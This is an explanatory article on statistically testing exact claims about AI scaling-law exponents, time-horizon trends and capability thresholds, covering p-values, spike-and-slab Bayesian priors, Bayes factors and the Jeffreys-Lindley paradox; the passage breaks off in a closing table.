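# Testing exact claims about AI scaling laws and capability thresholds

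## What is an exact claim about scaling or capability?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts an AI model's performance from its size, the amount of data it trains on, or the computing power used to train it. Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. They train many small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to predict how a large model will perform. Researchers also fit curves to measures of capability, such as the length of the tasks that successive models complete.

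Researchers often conclude from such fits that a quantity equals one value, or is so close to it that the difference does not matter. This is an exact claim. Examples are "the exponent is one third" and "the rate of progress has not changed". Other conclusions are one-sided claims, which only place a quantity above or below a threshold, as when a developer reports that a model has not reached a dangerous level of ability.

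These claims often rest on few data points. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Among those that reported how many data points they used to fit each law, the number ranged from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50.

### The scaling law

The most popular formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text:

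$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, one due to the limited number of parameters and the other to the limited amount of training data.

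Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of these runs, which they reconstructed from a published figure. They obtained A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658 and E = 1.8172. As an illustration, here is what those values give for a small model and for one seventy times larger on both counts, the size of Hoffmann and colleagues' own model Chinchilla:

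| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameter term | 0.3572 | 0.0815 |
| Data term | 0.3557 | 0.0752 |
| Irreducible loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Total loss | 2.5301 | 1.9739 |

The exponents α and β set how fast the reducible terms shrink. With α = 0.3478, every tenfold increase in parameters divides the parameter term by 10^0.3478, or about 2.23, whatever the model's starting size. The coefficients A and B set the level of these terms. Doubling A would double the parameter term in both columns without changing the factor of 2.23. Researchers argue so much about exponents because the proportional reduction from a better exponent grows with scale, while the reduction from a better coefficient stays the same.

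### Time horizons and thresholds

Loss is hard to interpret as a measure of what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon instead: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly timed skilled people on them, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted for each model a curve of the form

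$$p = \sigma\big(k\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, k is the steepness of the curve and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. Taking five as an illustration, a model with a one-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and, since the curve is symmetric, 20% of the time on five-hour ones.

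"Threshold" has two senses in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer's or regulator's policy requires some action. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two such thresholds, High for capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical for capability that could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. Both thresholds are defined in words, so an evaluator has to choose a measurable score to represent each one.

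An appearance scale is the model size, compute or loss at which an ability is said to emerge. If it exists, researchers have to estimate it, since nobody sets it. Li and colleagues note that some researchers have reported abilities in large models that smaller models lacked, and that others dispute the finding.

### Four types of claim

Some theories predict the value of an exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that loss falls with training time, and hence with the amount of data, as a power law with exponent 1/3. They attribute this to the softmax function, which turns a language model's raw outputs into probabilities. When the correct distribution is sharply peaked, they argue, softmax slows learning in a way that produces an exponent of 1/3 regardless of the details of the text. In support, they cite two published estimates of the exponent β, 0.28 and 0.37,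 and call both "close to 1/3". They may be, but that claim can't be tested until someone specifies how far from 1/3 would be too far. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, propose a rival theory in which the exponent depends on measurable statistics of the text. Their theory doesn't predict a universal value, but it also makes an exact claim for any given dataset.

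Another type of claim is that two exponents are equal, whatever their values. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained models with five different optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training). Fitting each optimizer separately gave values of α from 0.34 to 0.49, but these were unstable because A and α could shift together and leave the curve almost unchanged. They therefore proposed a law in which all five optimizers share the same exponents and differ only in how efficiently they use parameters and data. Sharing exponents can make a fit more stable even if the true exponents differ a little, so the success of the shared law does not by itself prove that the exponents are equal.

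Another kind of exact claim is that a trend's slope has not changed. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and fitted a straight line from 2019 to 2025, which implies a constant doubling time. They estimated it at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, but noted that progress might have sped up since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of about 196 days for the whole period, 131 for models since 2023 and 89 for models since 2024. Testing whether those figures reflect a real change of slope means testing the exact claim that the change is zero. The answer also depends on the scale of measurement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps, so a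 steady doubling time need not mean steady progress in ability.

Finally, someone may claim that a model is above or below a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Claims that an exponent has a predicted value, that two exponents are equal, or that a trend's slope hasn't changed can all be written as θ = θ₀. For the predicted exponent, θ₀ is 1/3. For the other two, θ is the difference between the exponents or the change in slope, and θ₀ is zero. A claim about a threshold has the form θ > θ₀ or θ < θ₀, so a range of values would make it true. If Astra's ability were slightly higher or lower than it is, the claim that it lies above the threshold would probably still be right. The claim that an exponent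 equals 1/3 is false if the exponent differs from 1/3 by any amount, unless the claim includes a stated margin.

A claim about the scale at which an ability appears can be exact, such as "this ability appears at a loss of 2.2", or one-sided, such as "this model is past the point where the ability appears".

### Estimates, errors and the meaning of "not significant"

The standard statistical terms are easiest to explain on a single example. Hoffmann and colleagues asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. Training compute C is roughly 6ND. If the developer minimises the loss under that constraint, the best model size grows as C^a, where

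$$a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \beta}$$

The exponent a equals 1/2 exactly when α and β are equal, in which case parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways, got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, and concluded that parameters and data should grow about equally.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that another laboratory runs its own experiments and gets 0.45. This is an estimate from limited data, and training a different set of models would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error, written s, is the typical size of the error this causes. Besiroglu and colleagues found theirs by bootstrapping. They drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, and refitted the law. They did this 4,000 times and measured how much the answers varied. In our invented example, the laboratory's standard error is 0.05.

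A 95% confidence interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 0.352 to 0.548. The 95% describes the method. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value.

To test whether a is 1/2, the laboratory divides the distance between its estimate and 1/2 by the standard error. The result, z, is 1 here. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from 1/2 if a were exactly 1/2. For z = 1, it is 0.32. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so the laboratory would write that its exponent is "not significantly different from 1/2".

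The value 0.40 is exactly as consistent with the data as 1/2, because it also lies one standard error from 0.45 and has a p-value of 0.32. Every other value between 0.352 and 0.548 passes the test too, so the result does not show that the true value equals 1/2.

Worse, a less precise experiment is more likely to find no significant difference from 1/2. Hoffmann and colleagues were disputing earlier advice to make a model 5.5 times larger when compute increases tenfold, which corresponds to an exponent a of about 0.74. If the invented laboratory had a standard error of 0.15, its estimate of 0.45 would not differ significantly from either 1/2 or 0.74, and the laboratory would have learned almost nothing about which advice to follow.

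Real fits have the same problem. Besiroglu and colleagues report that their value of B, 2,085, is not significantly different from the original value of 411. This fivefold difference fails to reach significance only because the standard error is about 1,293. Besiroglu and colleagues do not claim that the two values are equal, but a reader who took "not significantly different" to mean "the same" would be badly misled.

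Bayesian statistics instead calculates how probable the claim is, given the data. Someone first assigns probabilities to the possible values before seeing the data, and these are called the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if a given value were true. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior, the probabilities after seeing the data.

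Suppose that a can only be 0.40 or 0.50, with even odds. If errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−z²/2), which is the same for both values when the estimate is 0.45, so the posterior odds are still even. If the estimate were 0.49 instead, the data would be about five times more probable under 0.50 than under 0.40 (this ratio is a simple case of a Bayes factor), and the probability of 0.50 would rise from 50% to 83%.

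Whether a claim is exact or one-sided affects how closely a Bayesian result matches a p-value. Suppose the estimate is again 0.45 with standard error 0.05, and the prior is nearly flat, with no preference among the values that the data allow. The posterior probability that a is below 1/2 is then 84%, and the one-sided p-value for the opposite claim, that a is at least 1/2, is 16%. The two calculations are nearly the same, so they rarely lead to different conclusions. But the same flat prior gives "a is exactly 1/2" a probability of zero, before and after any data, because a single point has no width. To test the exact claim, a Bayesian has to put some probability on the point itself, and the result can then differ sharply from the p-value. The alternative is to test only whether a lies within some margin of 1/2, as in an equivalence test.

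### How much exactness a forecaster needs

For many purposes "about a third" is good enough. Extrapolation is less forgiving, because an error in an exponent compounds with distance.

Suppose that reducible loss falls with compute as C^(−γ). The ratio of a small run's reducible loss to a large run's is then the ratio of the large run's compute to the small run's, raised to the power γ. If γ is wrong by 0.005, the forecast loss ratio is wrong by a factor of 100^0.005, or 2.3%, over a hundredfold range of compute, and by about 6% over a hundred-thousandfold range. With the compute exponent of one sixth that Liu and Gore derive from their theory, a developer would need about 41% more compute to make up a 6% shortfall in reducible loss. For comparison, Besiroglu and colleagues' standard errors for α and β are each about 0.02, four times the error in γ assumed here.

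Rounding alone can distort a scaling law's predictions. The original paper reported β as 0.28, but its source files gave a more precise value of 0.2849. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that using the rounded value without changing B inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

Differences of this size are hard to see in a single training run. For the Chinchilla-sized model in the table above, 6% of the reducible loss is about 0.009, or half a percent of the total loss. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) report in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* that retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 4%.

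## How can a prior give one exact value a nonzero probability?

A continuous prior, flat or not, assigns zero probability to any single value, such as 1/2, and no amount of data can raise that probability.

### Wrinch, Jeffreys and Haldane

In 1918, the philosopher C. D. Broad described a version of this problem that involves counts instead of a continuous quantity. Suppose a population has n members, and the number that have some property is equally likely at the start to be anything from 0 to n. If all m members of a sample have the property, the probability that all n do is (m + 1)/(n + 1). So someone who had checked 1,000 of a million apple trees and found only apples on them would give the law "apple trees bear only apples" a probability of about 0.1%.

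The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys called this result preposterous. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) describes how it led him and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch to a remedy. Wrinch and Jeffreys (1921) noted that scientists come to treat inferences from a simple law as nearly certain after a limited number of observations. Under Broad's assumptions that would be a mistake, since the law stays improbable until someone has sampled nearly the whole population. Wrinch and Jeffreys took scientific practice to be sound, so they rejected the assumptions and gave the law a positive probability of its own from the outset, whatever the size of the population.

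Their argument doesn't settle which laws should get a nonzero probability. Probabilities add up to one, so at most ten values can each have a probability of a tenth or more, and somebody has to choose them. "Simple" values such as 1/2, or a difference of zero, are the natural candidates. A critic can also accept that scientists are confident in simple laws, but argue that they are confident only that the laws hold approximately.

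The same 1921 paper contains the odds form of Bayes' theorem, which keeps the initial belief apart from the evidence:

$$\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{alternative}\mid\text{data})} = BF_{01}\times\frac{P(\text{claim})}{P(\text{alternative})}$$

BF01 is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under the exact claim than under the alternative.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1932) considered whether two genes of the plant *Primula sinensis* lie on the same chromosome. If they lie on different chromosomes, exactly half of the offspring should show a new combination of the two traits. If they share a chromosome, the proportion can be anything from zero to a half. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different ones with probability 11/12. Haldane therefore put 11/12 of his prior on exactly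 0.5 and spread the other 1/12 evenly between 0 and 0.5. He then supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings showed new combinations. By his figures, these data are about 386 times more probable under the spread-out alternative than under 0.5. This outweighs the prior odds of 11 to 1 in favor of 0.5, and the probability of exactly 0.5 falls to 0.028.

Haldane got his prior probability of 11/12 by counting chromosomes. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the prior probability that a scaling exponent equals an exact value, so that probability is a judgement.

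Haldane also solved Broad's problem, by giving prior probability k to the hypothesis that a property never occurs and spreading the rest evenly over all possible rates. After n observations without the property, the probability that it never occurs is (n + 1)k/(nk + 1). If k is 1%, a thousand such observations raise this probability to 91%. It approaches 1 as n grows, for any k above zero.

Jeffreys published general tests of this type in 1935, usually with half the prior probability on the exact claim. When the statistician Dennis Lindley asked him in 1983 what his main contribution to statistics was, he named this idea. Etz and Wagenmakers speculate that Haldane's paper prompted Jeffreys to turn his earlier philosophy into a working test.

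### Building the prior

Statisticians now call such a prior "spike-and-slab." One example of an exact claim is that a, the exponent for how model size should grow with compute, equals 1/2.

The analyst first fixes the claimed value θ₀, here 1/2. That value has to come from a source other than the data used to test it, because a value chosen to match the estimate will always seem well supported. The analyst then gives θ₀ a prior probability π₀. The usual convention is π₀ = 1/2, but someone who doubts the claim can use a lower probability.

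The last step is to say what a might be if it isn't 1/2. A common choice is a bell curve with its centre at θ₀ and a standard deviation t, the slab width. (This t has nothing to do with the task length t in the time-horizon formula.) The central position treats departures in both directions alike and makes small ones more probable than large ones. If t = 0.1, 95% of the slab lies between about 0.30 and 0.70. The whole prior is

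$$\pi(\theta) = \pi_0\,\delta(\theta-\theta_0) + (1-\pi_0)\,\mathcal{N}(\theta;\,\theta_0,\,t^2)$$

where δ stands for a spike with all its area at one point and the second term is the bell curve.

*Contact, conflict, or opportunity?* (Cartier van Dissel, Lintner and colleagues, 2026), a study of school friendships, shows why a researcher might want this. It compares three theories using data from nearly 5,000 Czech students. One theory implies that students' preference for their own group doesn't change with the make-up of the class, so the slope relating the two is exactly zero. Of the other two, one predicts a positive slope and the other a negative one. The researchers put a spike at zero and split the slab there. This gave each theory a posterior probability, whereas an ordinary test could at best have failed to reject the zero-slope theory.

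The results also show that the two kinds of test can disagree. For friendships among students of lower socio-economic status, the slope differed significantly from zero at the 5% level, yet the posterior probability that it was exactly zero was still 0.50. For ethnicity, that probability was between 0.57 and 0.73. The standard errors for ethnicity are around 1, three or four times those for socio-economic status, so the prior probably had a large influence on the ethnicity figures, and I would not give them much weight.

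### The Bayes factor for a normal estimate

Suppose an experiment gives an estimate x with standard error s, and its errors follow a bell curve. If the exact claim is true, x is θ₀ plus an error, so x follows a bell curve with centre θ₀ and variance s². Its density at the observed estimate is

$$p(x\mid\text{claim}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,s}\,e^{-z^2/2},\qquad z=\frac{x-\theta_0}{s}$$

Under the alternative, x differs from θ₀ for two reasons. The true value departs from θ₀ by an amount drawn from the slab, with variance t², and the experiment adds its own error, with variance s². Independent variances add, so x follows a wider bell curve:

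$$p(x\mid\text{alternative}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(s^2+t^2)}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}\right)$$

Dividing the first density by the second gives

$$BF_{01} = \sqrt{1+\frac{t^2}{s^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\right)$$

Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, give the same formula in slightly different notation.

The square root favours the exact claim. A slab much wider than the standard error spreads its predictions over a range about t/s times as wide as the claim's, so it gives results near θ₀ a density about t/s times lower. The exponential counts against the claim and shrinks quickly as the estimate moves away from θ₀. When s is much larger than t, both factors are close to 1 and the data barely change the odds on the claim.

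Here are four invented experiments, all with t = 0.1 and even prior odds. The first two are those of the imprecise laboratory and the more precise one in the earlier example.

| Estimate | s | z | Square root | Exponential | BF01 | Probability of exactly 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.33 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 54% |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | −1 | 2.24 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 60% |
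| 0.51 | 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 0.61 | 6.13 | 86% |
| 0.53 | 0.01 | 3 | 10.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 10% |

The first three estimates are all "not significantly different from 1/2", but only the third gives the claim much support. That estimate landed within 0.01 of 1/2, even though the slab allowed for values much further away. The remaining 14% of the probability forms a narrow bell curve around 0.51.

The 86% depends on the even prior odds. Someone who gave the claim only a 10% chance beforehand would multiply odds of 1 to 9 by the same 6.13 and end at about 40%. Berger and Delampady's *Rejoinder* (1987) therefore recommends concentrating on the Bayes factor, which does not involve π₀. The Bayes factor still depends on t, so it still requires prior judgement.

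### The same Bayes factor from a continuous fit

Software for fitting scaling laws usually works with continuous priors. Fortunately, a researcher can get the Bayes factor from such a fit without ever programming a spike. Under the slab alone, Bayes' rule gives the posterior density at θ₀:

$$p(\theta_0\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid\theta_0)\,g(\theta_0)}{p(x\mid\text{alternative})}$$

where g is the slab's density. Dividing both sides by g(θ₀) leaves

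$$\frac{p(\theta_0\mid x)}{g(\theta_0)} = \frac{p(x\mid\theta_0)}{p(x\mid\text{alternative})} = BF_{01}$$

This is the Savage-Dickey ratio, named after the statisticians Leonard Savage and James Dickey. In the third experiment above, the slab's density at 1/2 is 3.99 before the data and 24.4 afterwards, and 24.4/3.99 is again about 6.1. The ratio only compares the heights of the two curves at 1/2. The continuous posterior still gives that point a probability of zero, so turning the ratio into a probability requires a spike with a stated π₀.

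In practice, a program draws thousands of values from the posterior, and the researcher uses them to estimate its height at θ₀. The estimate is poor when θ₀ is far out in the tail, where there are few draws. The prior also needs a definite height at θ₀, which rules out a flat prior with no limits.

The slab's height at θ₀ affects the Bayes factor more than its exact shape does. Jeffreys preferred a Cauchy curve, which has heavier tails than a bell curve. For an estimate 1.96 standard errors from the claim, based on 100 observations, Berger and Delampady report a Bayes factor of 1.91 with Jeffreys's prior and 1.86 with a bell curve of the same height at θ₀. Doubling t halves that height and can nearly double the Bayes factor.

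A real fit has other unknowns, which statisticians call nuisance parameters. For a test of α = 1/3 in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, these are A, B, β and E. The Savage-Dickey ratio equals the Bayes factor if the exact model gives the nuisance parameters the same prior that the continuous model gives them when α = 1/3. This condition holds if α is independent of the nuisance parameters in the continuous model's prior and the exact model keeps the same prior on the nuisance parameters.

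This condition is easy to break by accident. A is the size of the parameter term for a model with one parameter, which is a strange quantity to have beliefs about. A researcher might sensibly put a prior on K, the size of the term at a billion parameters, and make K independent of α. A then depends on α, because A equals K × 10^(9α). If the exact model's prior for A doesn't account for this dependence, the ratio of densities needs a correction to give the Bayes factor.

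### Can an exact claim be true?

Many statisticians think that testing an exact hypothesis means testing something everyone already knows is false. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2014) collects their views. Ward Edwards and colleagues wrote in 1963 that in typical applications, everyone concerned knows from the outset that the exact hypothesis is false. For about 15 years, Joseph Kadane looked for exact hypotheses he might seriously believe, and he found only one, in a test of an astrologer.

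Berger and Delampady concede most of this. Vitamin C surely has some effect on the common cold, they write, even if it is minuscule. Even where an effect might be zero, as with extrasensory perception, small biases in the experiment would usually keep the measured quantity from being exactly zero. They reply that the exact value can stand for a small interval around it. People care about whether vitamin C has a negligible effect, and it's reasonable to give the hypothesis that it does a substantial probability.

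They conclude that the point is a good substitute for the interval if the interval extends at most a quarter of a standard error on either side of θ₀. Under fairly mild conditions on the prior and the estimate, the error in the Bayes factor is then at most about 10%. With a standard error of s = 0.01, a test of "exactly 1/2" is also a test of "between 0.4975 and 0.5025".

Besiroglu and colleagues' standard errors for α and β are about 0.02, so at that precision the corresponding interval around 1/3 extends 0.005 either way. Asking whether an exponent is exactly 1/3 or merely within 0.005 of it would make little difference to the Bayes factor. (Errors in the scaling formula itself are another matter, since they can shift the estimate by more than this.)

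The substitution fails when the data are precise enough to distinguish the interval from the point. Suppose we replace the spike at 1/2 with a narrow bell curve of standard deviation 0.0025 and keep t = 0.1. For the estimate of 0.51 with s = 0.01, the Bayes factor stays at about 6.1. But if a much larger experiment gives 0.503 with s = 0.001, the point version yields a Bayes factor of 1.1, which is practically no evidence either way, while the narrow bell curve yields 20 in favour of "close to 1/2". With precise data, a researcher has to decide how close is close enough and build that into the prior.

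José Bernardo objects to the lump of probability itself. He points out in *Comment* (2009) that if π₀ stays fixed as the data grow, the test will wrongly accept the exact claim whenever the true value lies within roughly a standard error of the claimed value. If the true exponent in the third invented experiment is 0.51, the test has given a false claim a probability of 86%. More data would fix that mistake, because with the same estimate and s = 0.002, the data would favour the slab by about 5,300 to 1. But an estimate of 0.502 would then be one standard error from 1/2, and the test would give exactly 1/2 a probability of 97%, even if the true exponent were 0.502.

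If a difference of 0.002 is too small to matter, the test has reached a useful conclusion, but if it does matter, Bernardo is right that a prior belief in 1/2 has misled the analyst. He prefers to measure how far the plausible values lie from the claimed one, which doesn't require giving any exact value a nonzero prior probability. Cousins quotes Bernardo as later conceding that some scientists may be willing to concentrate their prior in this way, although Bernardo thinks they often want an analysis that doesn't assume such precise knowledge.

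Particle physicists often have such knowledge, or at least believe they do. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in 1992 that anyone testing for a fifth force of nature should give "no such force" a probability like 1/2 and spread the rest over the possible strengths and ranges. Cousins gives the photon's mass as a case where most of the prior belief is at exactly zero. The established theory allows protons to decay, but the formula for the rate contains a factor of about 10^−187, so no experiment could distinguish the rate from zero.

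He also describes a search for a rare decay of a particle called the kaon. A slight extension of the established theory allowed the decay at a rate of perhaps 10^−17. The planned experiment could detect rates of about 10^−12, and the range worth exploring reached up to about 10^−8. The interval that counts as "zero" was far narrower than the measurement error, and the error was far smaller than the width of the slab. A point and a wide slab describe a problem well under these conditions.

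Physicists don't treat every zero this way. Before they first observed the weak force producing single top quarks, they tested the hypothesis that this never happens, but few believed it because established theory predicted the process. They mainly wanted to measure its rate. Cousins suggests that the difference from other fields comes from physics' well-tested core laws. He says it is natural to care less about exact parameter values when the model itself is doubtful.

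Scaling laws have no core theory that is as well established. If Liu and Gore's derivation of 1/3 is sound, it gives a reason to assign exactly 1/3 a nonzero probability before looking at the data, which a fitted exponent that happens to fall near a round fraction does not.

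## How much does the conclusion depend on the prior?

A spike-and-slab prior needs a spike weight π₀ and a slab width t, and the data cannot determine either. Readers who disagree with the spike weight can easily correct for it. A badly chosen slab width is a more serious problem because it changes the Bayes factor.

### Spike weight and slab width

Suppose an experiment estimates the exponent a at 0.52 with a standard error of 0.01, which is two standard errors from 1/2. With t = 0.1, BF01 is 1.4, and readers can multiply their own prior odds on a = 1/2 by that number. Berger and Sellke recommend π₀ = 1/2 for researchers who want to publish a probability (*Testing a Point Null Hypothesis*, 1987). They argue that nobody would be convinced by a researcher who gave a claim a prior probability of 0.1 and then rejected it because its posterior probability was 0.05.

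If we double the slab width to 0.2, BF01 rises from 1.4 to 2.7. The same change would hardly affect an ordinary estimate. Under the slab alone, the posterior mean of a moves by only 0.00015, and with more data it would move even less. The Bayes factor doesn't behave this way. When s is much smaller than t, its formula simplifies to

$$BF_{01}\approx\frac{t}{s}\,e^{-z^2/2}$$

so doubling t doubles BF01 however precise the experiment is. Enough data will eventually outweigh a factor of two, because the Bayes factor itself heads towards zero or infinity. But the factor of two never shrinks, and it matters whenever the evidence is modest.

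### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

The following table shows how the approximate Bayes factor changes as s shrinks, with z fixed at 2 (p = 0.046) and t at 0.1. The last column gives the z at which the Bayes factor would be 1.

| s | Estimate of a | BF01 | Probability of exactly 1/2, from even odds | z at which BF01 = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 34% | 1.18 |
| 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 36% | 1.65 |
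| 0.01 | 0.52 | 1.4 | 58% | 2.16 |
| 0.003 | 0.506 | 4.5 | 82% | 2.65 |

An ordinary test rejects the claim at the 5% level in every row. The Bayes factor counts mildly against the claim when s is 0.1 or 0.03, but supports it when s is 0.01 or 0.003. This is an example of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, in which data with a fixed small p-value come to favour the exact claim as the sample grows. Jeffreys described the effect in 1939, and Lindley published the paradox in 1957. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives an example with z = 1.96, 16,818 observations, even prior odds and a slab as wide as the error of a single observation. The test rejects the claim at the 5% level, but the claim has a posterior probability of 95%.

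The conflict arises because a p-value doesn't depend on what the alternative predicts. With s = 0.003, the estimate misses 1/2 by 0.006, which is a little unlucky if the claim is true. But if the claim is false, the slab implies that *a* typically differs from 1/2 by something like 0.1, and an estimate this close had less than a 5% chance. In a 1939 passage quoted in *This behavior strikes us as ideal*, Jeffreys explained that data can support an exact claim because the claim specifies a single value while the alternative allows a range.

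*Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues, 2017) discusses results that Jahn and colleagues published in 1987 for a subject who supposedly could influence a random event generator by thought. The subject had 52,263,470 successes in 104,490,000 trials, or 50.018%, which gives a p-value of about 0.0003. Yet with a standard slab that covers all success rates from 0 to 1, the data favour a rate of exactly 1/2 by about 19 to 1.

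This result depends heavily on the slab. Few people who believe in psychokinesis expect success rates of 70%. As an illustration, a bell curve with t = 0.001 gives about 33 to 1 against exactly 1/2, and the Bayes factor changes direction at a t of about 0.034. (A tiny bias in the generator could also produce such a result.)

Robert objects to holding z fixed as the sample grows, and so do Ormerod and colleagues. If the claim is false, z grows with the square root of the sample size and both methods eventually reject the claim. If the claim is true, z keeps varying around zero and BF01 tends to grow. Ormerod and colleagues conclude that a true conflict between the methods is extremely unlikely in large samples.

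This is too strong if researchers keep rejecting claims at the 5% level. When a claim is exactly true, 5% of experiments still give a z beyond ±1.96, however large the experiments are. At s = 0.003, the Bayes factor would correctly favour the claim in about 84% of those cases.

### Why the slab needs a limit

In 1957, the statistician M. S. Bartlett pointed out a related problem. If the data stay fixed and the slab gets wider, BF01 grows without limit, whatever the estimate. An estimate five standard errors from the claimed value would normally be overwhelming evidence against the claim. But with a slab about 268,000 standard errors wide, the Bayes factor is neutral, and with any wider slab it favours the claim.

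Much narrower slabs can still be too wide. Suppose a researcher who wants the prior to have little influence uses t = 1 for the exponent a. An estimate of 0.53 with s = 0.01 is three standard errors from 1/2, but BF01 is 1.1, slightly in favour of the claim. The alternative does worse because this slab puts 62% of its probability on absurd values of a, below zero or above one.

A flat prior with no limits at all is called improper, because its total probability is infinite. Suppose its height is c everywhere. The likelihood of x, added up over all possible values of θ, is 1 for an estimate with bell-curve errors, so the Bayes factor is

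$$BF_{01}=\frac{p(x\mid\theta_0)}{c}$$

For the estimate of 0.52 with s = 0.01, the numerator is 5.4, so the data favour the claim by 5.4 to 1 if c = 1 but count against it by almost 2 to 1 if c = 10. When a researcher only wants to estimate θ, c cancels out and the flat prior is harmless, which is why people get into the habit of using it. In a test of an exact claim, c stays in the answer, and because nothing determines its value, a researcher could choose it to get any conclusion.

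Villa and Walker (2015) show in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that lowering the spike weight π₀ cannot compensate for letting the slab width t grow without limit. If π₀ falls more slowly than 1/t, the posterior probability of the claim goes to one. If it falls faster, the posterior probability goes to zero whatever the data. If it falls in proportion to 1/t, the claim has a prior probability of zero but a positive posterior probability, which is incoherent. The slab width therefore has to be finite.

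### Two readings of the paradox

Statisticians still disagree about what the paradox means. Robert sees it mainly as a warning about vague priors. He points out that growing the sample and widening the slab are mathematically equivalent, since the Bayes factor depends only on z and the ratio t/s. When the alternative becomes completely vague, the only definite information left is that θ might equal θ₀. It then makes sense for the Bayes factor to favor the claim, because someone who can't say anything about the alternative has no grounds for choosing it. On this reading, the result isn't paradoxical, and it is a good reason to ban improper priors from such tests.

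Wagenmakers and Ly (2022), in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, argue that the effect was central to Jeffreys's method from the start. Evidence for a true exact claim grows with the square root of the sample size, so Jeffreys thought it a mistake to reject claims at a constant number of standard errors. In the table above, the point where the evidence turns against the claim moves from 1.18 standard errors to 2.65. Wagenmakers and Ly also interpret the slab as an implicit correction for selection, because an analyst who is free to pick any value of θ after seeing the data will always find one that fits better than θ₀.

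The paradox doesn't require prior probability at a single point. We can replace the spike at 1/2 with the narrow bell curve from the previous section, which has a standard deviation of 0.0025. With s = 0.003 and z = 2, for example, the Bayes factor is then 7.9 in favour of "close to 1/2", even though the p-value for exactly 1/2 is still 0.046. So a critic can't escape the paradox just by denying that any exponent is exactly 1/2.

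These readings are more compatible than they may sound. In a later review, *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, Robert (2022) agrees that the rejection line can't stay at a constant multiple of the standard error, and credits Jeffreys with showing this. In practice, someone has to defend a particular slab. This seems feasible for scaling exponents, because they have no units and their published values mostly lie between zero and one. It is much harder for coefficients. The two published values of B differ fivefold although they come from largely the same runs, so a slab for B would have to be very wide, and Robert's warning would apply in full.

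### How much can a p-value count against an exact claim?

Some conclusions hold for a whole class of slabs. Berger and Sellke found the lowest posterior probability an exact claim can have, given the p-value and even prior odds, if someone chooses the slab after seeing the data to make the claim look as bad as possible. The last column below gives their results as Bayes factors.

| Slabs allowed | Lowest probability, p = 0.05 | Lowest probability, p = 0.01 | Largest BF10, p = 0.05 |
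| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 12.8% | 3.5% | 6.8 |
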